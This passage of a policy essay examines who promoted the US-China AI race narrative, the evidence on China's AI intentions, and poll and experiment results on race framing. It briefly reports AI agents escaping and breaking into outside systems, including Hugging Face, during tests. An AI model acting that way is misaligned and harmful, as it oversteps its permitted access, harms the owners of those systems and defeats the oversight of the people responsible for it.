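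*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat. It accepts that some people promoting the race believe in it.

### Officials with their own reasons

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, gives officials a larger part in spreading the race premise than Transformer does. It traces the idea of an AI cold war largely to state actors and policy commentators who treated AI as a security matter. In 2019, Trump's defence secretary, Mark Esper, asked technology companies to help the military keep up with China, and the restrictions on Huawei began the same year.

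The two accounts are hard to separate because the same people often appear in both. The National Security Commission on AI was an official body, but many of its members came from the industry. It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and complained that the government "still operates at human speed, not machine speed". Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, later funded a think tank that continued its work. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine critical of military spending, describes the desires for profit and military superiority as "often intertwined" among people who spread the race message.

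Biden's senior officials were much more concerned about China than they said in public. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with them had come back to China. They mentioned ethics, misinformation and jobs, but gave the impression that nothing mattered as much as beating China in the AI race.

### What safety advocates added

Transformer names several organisations that helped form this thinking. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND (a research institute that advises the government) and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Dario Amodei credited a RAND draft for the "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay.

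These grants explain how people worried about catastrophe got officials to listen to them. They don't show that the foundation wanted anyone to talk about a race, but some people in this network talked about one, and still do. In late 2025 Ben Buchanan, one of the officials behind the chip controls, co-wrote a Foreign Affairs essay called *The AI Grand Bargain*, with the subtitle "What America Needs to Win the Innovation Race" (Buchanan and Collins, 2025).

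The advocates' ideas may have mattered more than their money. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, three beliefs spread among Washington policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good. Writers on AI risk had discussed all three for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed sudden takeoffs and a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which was largely a warning about losing control of AI.

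*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) helps explain how a warning like that can become a reason to race. It describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligence will overpower all the others, and an "extinction doctrine", which holds that nobody will be able to control it. Believers in either doctrine tend to expect AI to take over AI research and improve extremely fast. They disagree mainly about whether the builders will stay in charge. So an official who hears the whole warning, but assumes that American engineers will solve the control problem, has a strong argument for building superintelligence first.

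The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the charge against advocates most bluntly, saying that the people who voice the greatest fear of AI have done "as much to prop up and speed along industry development as anything". It argues that their warnings make AI look all-powerful, feed the idea that China must not have it, and reduce a broad debate to a choice between going faster and going slower. The institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, thinks talk of AGI mainly serves to attract investment and excuse governments from regulating existing AI.

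The institute offers little evidence for this. It supports the first claim with an interview of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who became alarmed about his field, and the arms-race claim with an article co-written by Paul Triolo, who also wrote the Cairo Review's attack on the chip controls. The institute also competes with safety advocates for the attention of officials, who it thinks should focus on present harms. Its view that AI's powers are mostly a myth was easier to hold in 2025 than in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

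Even if the institute is wrong about AGI, it could still be right about the effect of the warnings. If AI is that powerful, governments that hear a truthful warning about it also learn that there is something to win. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds an "AI nationalism" that tied the technology to American business and democracy and left little room for criticism. It attributes this to the industry, but one of its examples of extravagant promises comes from Stuart Russell, a leading safety researcher, who put the cash value of AI at no less than $14 quadrillion. A senator who believed that estimate would have had a strong reason to want the United States to get AI first, even while fearing it.

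The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) draws too sharp a line between a camp that warned of catastrophe and another that promoted the race, whose stories it says eventually clashed. Amodei and Aschenbrenner told both stories. Aschenbrenner is also hard to place because he profits if governments act on his essay, though he may believe all of it. Soon after publishing it, he started a fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that mainly invests in energy, chips and data centres.

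### Who came first

| Years | Companies and contractors | US officials | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Booz Allen's article; Zuckerberg's testimony; Altman briefs intelligence officials | Defence circles take notice of China's plan | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against race rhetoric |
| 2019–21 | Industry figures sit on the AI commission | Huawei restrictions; the commission's report | CSET scholars propose tighter chip controls |
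| 2022–23 | Scale's Pentagon deal | Chip controls | Amodei tells the Senate that a pause would hand power to adversaries |
| 2024–25 | Campaigns against state AI laws | A government commission proposes a national AGI project; Trump's Action Plan | Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays |

Judging by the dates, safety advocates were probably not the main source of the general belief that America and China are in an AI race. In March 2019, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* already described such a race as having "long since established itself" in practice. Anthropic didn't exist yet, and the CSET scholars had not joined the government. Until then, the best-known contribution from people worried about AI risk was a warning against race talk.

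If the OpenAI of 2017 counts as a safety organisation, then safety advocates were among the first to promote the belief in a race to AGI. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI was then a non-profit that described itself as a careful developer of a dangerous technology, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. But Altman was asking for money, so it seems fair to count him with the companies.

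Safety advocates were certainly prominent in spreading the race premise later. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The essay may have influenced the recommendation, but companies were making similar arguments, and the timing doesn't show which of them influenced the commissioners.

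Safety advocates' responsibility also depends on which belief did the damage. In 2025 some of Trump's advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was close but kept talking about the race, which they redefined as a contest for customers. Opponents of state laws mostly relied on the older argument that rules slow American companies down, which Zuckerberg had used in 2018. Safety advocates contributed little to either argument.

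### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks China is not trying to build superintelligence first. If it were, advocates who said so would only have been describing the world. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he writes that the story of the two countries racing to dominate the world began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He argues that a race requires at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West describes AI this way. The companies racing to AGI are mostly American, and they are racing each other. He made the same case in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China. But he accepts that AI might one day give the leading country an advantage it could keep indefinitely, so his disagreement with Aschenbrenner is mainly about what China is doing.

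China's official plans support him. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national strategy, aims to get AI into factories, services and other industries to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is milder language than one would expect from a government that thought it had to get there first. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds much less like the goal of a race.

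The Chinese government's actions fit its plans. It has not gathered the country's compute into a single project, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of several Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised around $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a general AI institute in Beijing, doubts that bigger language models will be enough and thinks a truly general AI must be able to act in the physical world.

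There is evidence on the other side:

- In 2018 Xi Jinping told China to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports.
- Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics, according to sources that Amadori and colleagues collect.
- Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds the sense that technology is becoming a zero-sum contest in Beijing as well as Washington.
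- In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model that Axios described as performing at the frontier.

Kimi K3 is good evidence that Chinese companies can compete, but weaker evidence that the state is racing for a decisive weapon. Moonshot let anyone download the model's weights, which would be odd for the government to allow if it hoped to monopolise the technology. Xi's order shows that he wants China to lead in AI, as he wants it to lead in many industries.

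A more serious difficulty is that public plans reveal little about secret ones. The chip shortage also makes China's intentions harder to judge. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that China's focus on applications suits its strengths, and that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money. A supporter of export controls could answer that the controls are working and that this is why China isn't racing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, partly answers this when he says the AI+ plan is very much in line with how the Communist Party thought about AI six years earlier, before the chip controls.

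The scholars who deny that China is racing often rely on the same work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, as do Amadori and colleagues. Amadori and colleagues also work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that want limits on superintelligence. Sheehan and other China specialists reach similar conclusions from Chinese documents, so their agreement counts for more. The evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that China's government wants to lead in AI and use it everywhere, but has not organised itself to build superintelligence first. American advocates who wrote as if it had went beyond what they knew.

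Beijing could still change its mind, and Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling. If that happens, both sides of this argument will say events proved them right.

### Safety researchers in China

Race talk may also weaken advocates of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. Ng says the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

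These are two people's impressions, and the first comes second-hand from an American critic of the rivalry. But the mechanism is easy to believe, because American advocates face the same one at home. Someone in Beijing who proposes a slow and careful approach can expect a colleague to ask why China should hold back when the US government has announced that it intends to dominate.

Contact between the two countries' researchers has suffered as well. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese government told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that Americans would press them for secrets or detain them as bargaining chips. In-person meetings have been useful. At one in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and foreign scientists proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that would substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction.

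Chinese safety researchers still have some influence. In July 2026 China formed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to promote AI governance. The Irish Times headline *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026) presents the organisation as a move in the rivalry. It may well be one, but it could still give people who care about safety an official place to work.

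Safety advocates didn't write the first line of the White House document that drew the complaint in Shanghai. They are more closely connected to the chip controls, which probably did more than any speech to convince Chinese officials that Washington wanted to hold their country back. I know of no Chinese researcher who has specifically blamed American safety advocates.

### Would it have spread without them?

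Defenders of competition framing say that the race premise would have spread whatever advocates did. The AI Now Institute, an unlikely source, supplies some of the best evidence for this. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japanese dominance in AI. There was almost no AI safety movement at the time, so American officials can evidently come to believe in an AI race without encouragement from safety advocates.

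The defenders add that if advocates had kept quiet about China, companies that oppose regulation would have had the subject to themselves. That is true, but advocates could have disputed the premise instead, as Ó hÉigeartaigh has done since 2018. He didn't stop it from spreading, which suggests that opposition would have achieved little, but he was arguing without the help of the best-funded think tanks in his field or the head of Anthropic. Nobody knows how Washington would have reacted if they had said, in 2021 or 2024, that China did not seem to be racing to AGI.

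Safety advocates' support for the race premise may also have had influence out of proportion to their numbers. A defence contractor has an obvious interest in saying that China is catching up. When someone who is frightened of AI says that America must still build it first, listeners are more likely to take it as an honest judgement. Amodei is an imperfect example, because his company competes with Chinese ones, but the CSET scholars had no commercial interest in the claim.

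Transformer's article leans towards blaming the industry. Its funding might have influenced this, since Open Philanthropy's successor also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. But the article does name Open Philanthropy's grantees, and the dates support its emphasis on companies.

My best guess is that safety advocates added little to the general belief in an AI race, which companies and officials had established by 2019 and would have kept alive for their own purposes. The defenders are right that advocates did not start the race story. But advocates added considerably more to its most dangerous version, the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate for good, and some of them made that belief respectable. Biden's officials planned around it, though the evidence that China shared it was thin.

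## What polls and experiments show about the race argument

Safety advocates repeated the race argument partly because they thought it persuaded people whom other arguments did not. Researchers can test this by showing different arguments to different groups and comparing what each group then supports. The few studies that have done this for AI suggest that the race argument persuades the public no better than other arguments, and sometimes less well.

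### An arms-race experiment from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an early experiment of this kind. In June 2018, years before ChatGPT or the chip controls, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the details. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others also read a short news article with one of three messages, which the researchers assigned at random:

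- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of all humanity. The article quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

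On average people agreed weakly with both, and many saw no conflict between them. Neither the call to stay ahead of China nor Hawking's appeal had a detectable effect. Musk's warning cut agreement with more military spending by 27 per cent, though Zhang and Dafoe write in their summary that it "slightly decreases" support. The figure may be a large proportional fall from an already low score.

This result may be unreliable for two reasons. Musk and Hawking gave almost the same warning about war, yet only Musk's had an effect, which may be due more to his reputation in 2018 than to the arms-race argument. The study also made six comparisons, one for each pairing of three messages with two statements. Even if no message had any effect, six tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time.

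The failure of the nationalist message is also hard to interpret. The control group had already read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only what a call to win adds, not the effect of hearing about the race, which matters more for entrenchment. And the statements were about weapons and cooperation, whereas safety advocates mostly want to know whether talk of China increases support for safety rules.

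### Newer tests of messages about AI

Short messages can change what people think about AI policy, so the weak results of 2018 don't show that people's views on AI are fixed. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's effects on the environment. Good news about those effects lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies.

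In the experiment described in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States*, warnings about China also shifted the foreign-policy views of Democrats and Republicans in parallel, whoever delivered them, but did not reduce the two parties' hostility towards each other. This is discouraging for advocates who hope that a common rival will make Congress less partisan about AI.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, January 2026) compares voters' responses to statements about AI by several public figures, whose names were withheld. David Sacks's call to "do everything we can to help our companies win" got 35 per cent agreement and 21 per cent disagreement. Pope Leo's call for the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment got 60 per cent agreement. The comparison is unfair to Sacks, because he was asking for specific things such as less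 red tape, while voters could agree with the Pope's statement without giving anything up. The researchers' excerpt from Sacks's statement also doesn't name China. The survey came from the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption of state AI laws.

The most useful evidence for advocates may come from focus groups, although these are small and the organisers did not assign messages at random. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026, in which participants reacted to a script about AI risk as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had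 not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had dismissed catastrophe as fearmongering now took it seriously.

The conservatives also worried more than the liberals about China getting hold of chips. Some of the conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. The group was small, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement, whereas officials who raise the same objection usually treat it as a reason not to regulate.

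### What happened when the subject was clean energy

Climate advocates have used the race argument for longer, but good research on its use in climate debates is also scarce. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) reviewed public opinion on the energy transition and listed international competitiveness among the subjects that needed more study.

The centre-left think tank Third Way has polled on the race argument for clean energy and favours it. Sagatelova and Becker (2024), in *How To Talk About Clean Energy and China in 2024*, report that likely voters were more willing to support investment in clean energy when told it would make the country more competitive with China. An earlier Third Way memo, *America's Will to Win*, also found that voters rallied behind homegrown clean energy. Third Way wanted to help Democrats answer Republican attacks, and the 2024 memo doesn't give the size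 of the effect. The result is still plausible, though it concerns investment in an industry, which is the kind of policy the race argument suits best.

Gainous and Merry's experiment, reported in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, compared three ways of presenting climate change as a security problem. The strongest, which stressed dependence on foreign energy, moved Republicans in the intended direction but moved Democrats the other way. This is closer to security framing than to competition framing, but the risk is similar. The result suggests that an argument chosen to win over opponents can put off people who already agreed, and a poll that reports only the average will not show either effect.

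*AI Toplines* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, shows a hint of the same pattern for AI. Among Republicans, 65 per cent favoured government testing of AI models for national-security risks and 66 per cent favoured a formal safety review before release. Among Democrats, the figures were 56 and 64 per cent. Support for the national-security version was therefore no higher among Republicans and noticeably lower among Democrats. The two questions differed in other ways, though. The first described testing that the Trump administration was already doing, which may have put Democrats off by itself.

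### Why the polls seem to disagree

Polls conflict on whether Americans care about winning the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported "a resounding yes" on whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported nearly the opposite from a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters.

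Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on 3,488 adults, falls somewhere in between. Three other polls help explain the difference. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a poll for Fox News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers one by Associated Press-NORC, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) covers one by Politico.

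| Survey | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10 | 37% gave it 10, and 72% gave it 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Say how important US leadership is | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 | Rate several aims for the government | About 80% put high importance on human control of AI, slightly under half on competing with China |
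| Balara, December 2025 | Choose careful development or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% fast |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Choose stricter rules or keeping the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Say whether slowing down is acceptable if the country may fall behind | Split |

The results of the first two surveys are more similar than their headlines suggest. In both, about three-quarters of people rated US leadership in the upper part of the scale, if Pew's "somewhat important" counts. Both surveys also asked people to rate this goal by itself, so they didn't have to choose between it and other goals.

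RAND's researchers asked the same 2,000 people about safety. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 48 per cent gave 10 out of 10 to having someone monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, and 78 per cent gave it at least 6. Since 72 per cent gave US leadership at least 6, at least half the sample must have rated both goals that highly. Researchers would have to ask these people to choose between the two goals to learn which one they would give up.

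People usually choose safety when pollsters make them choose between it and faster AI development. Gallup found in 2025 that 79 per cent of Americans thought it important that their country have more advanced AI than others, but they still preferred to keep safety and security rules even if development slowed. Gallup's partner in this research, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), is the Special Competitive Studies Project. This think tank continued the work of Eric Schmidt's AI commission and had no obvious reason to want that answer.

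But poll results depend on the options offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to focus on safety review, and 19 per cent wanted it to focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. In another question, 71 per cent put keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage above giving developers freedom to innovate. Someone could quote the first result to show that voters reject the race and the second to show that they embrace it, but in both questions the less popular option was the one that gave companies more freedom.

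Sponsors choose a poll's answer options, and some have a stake in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones 2026, Semafor) reported that guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers' groups whose members AI threatens, paid for that survey. The AI Policy Institute, another poll sponsor, is sympathetic to regulation. But polls by Fox News and the Associated Press, which have no such stake, point the same way, so sponsors' interests can't explain the whole pattern.

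The Politico poll is the best evidence on the other side. It found that 63 per cent of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents divided over whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Politico published the poll days after Amodei called for a slowdown, so respondents may still have been learning which side their party was on. But I suspect the question itself explains much of the difference. A voter can support stricter rules and assume that American companies will cope with them, whereas a slowdown sounds like losing ground on purpose. If so, we can't infer much about the public's tolerance for pacing from its tolerance for testing and reporting rules.

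Support for stopping AI development altogether varies even more with the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63 per cent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred it to mandatory safety standards. Neither question mentioned China.

### What advocates can use

Advocates don't seem to need the race argument to win public support for testing, incident reports or similar rules, because large majorities already support such rules, including among Republicans. An advocate only needs an answer ready for when an opponent brings up China. The race argument fits naturally with export controls, and the AI Policy Institute found that 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats favour them.

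The lead argument asks voters to give up part of an American lead for the sake of caution, but few of them may think there is a lead to give up. Only 12 per cent of people Pew surveyed thought the United States was ahead in developing AI, while 36 per cent thought China was. Someone who believes the country is losing will hear the argument as a proposal to fall further behind. Advocates who warn that China is catching up therefore make their own proposal less persuasive.

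Cooperation has more support than talk in Washington would suggest. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards, 55 per cent were in favour and 26 per cent against, even though the question included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. Republicans were more closely divided, at 49 to 33. Among the people in RAND's survey who chose someone to run advanced AI, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues found that those who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over nobody. Gallup found that support for building AI weapons depended on whether other countries built them first, as it would if people thought they were in a trust dilemma.

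In Gallup's survey, 85 per cent agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI. That is a much weaker claim than the race premise. The polls cannot show whether safety advocates helped to spread either belief.

### The people the argument is meant for

These surveys sampled the public, but advocates mostly use the race argument on officials, whose views can differ greatly from the public's. TIME reported in 2024 that a large majority of voters doubted that the country should race China without domestic rules, but the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, revoked Biden's AI order and tried to override state AI laws. A national poll is also of limited use to an advocate who needs one committee chair's vote, as climate advocates needed Joe Manchin's, because the race argument can succeed by persuading that person alone.

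There is one good experiment on politicians, described in Schiff and Schiff (2024), *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021, two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. Some emails emphasised competition, including the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others emphasised ethics and told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only basic information about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

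The published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that emails with a story raised legislators' engagement by 34 per cent compared with the control emails, and those with expert information raised it by 28 per cent. Legislators in both parties responded to emails about ethics as readily as to those about competition.

This result is evidence against the view that politicians listen only when they hear about China, but it isn't conclusive. Clicking on a link is much easier than voting for a bill, and an assistant may have clicked instead of the legislator. State legislators don't run China policy, so an official at the National Security Council might react quite differently. In 2021, few state legislators had any reason to worry about losing an AI race. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would be to send some congressional offices a safety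 proposal with the argument about China and others the same proposal without it, then see which offices agreed to a meeting or backed the bill.
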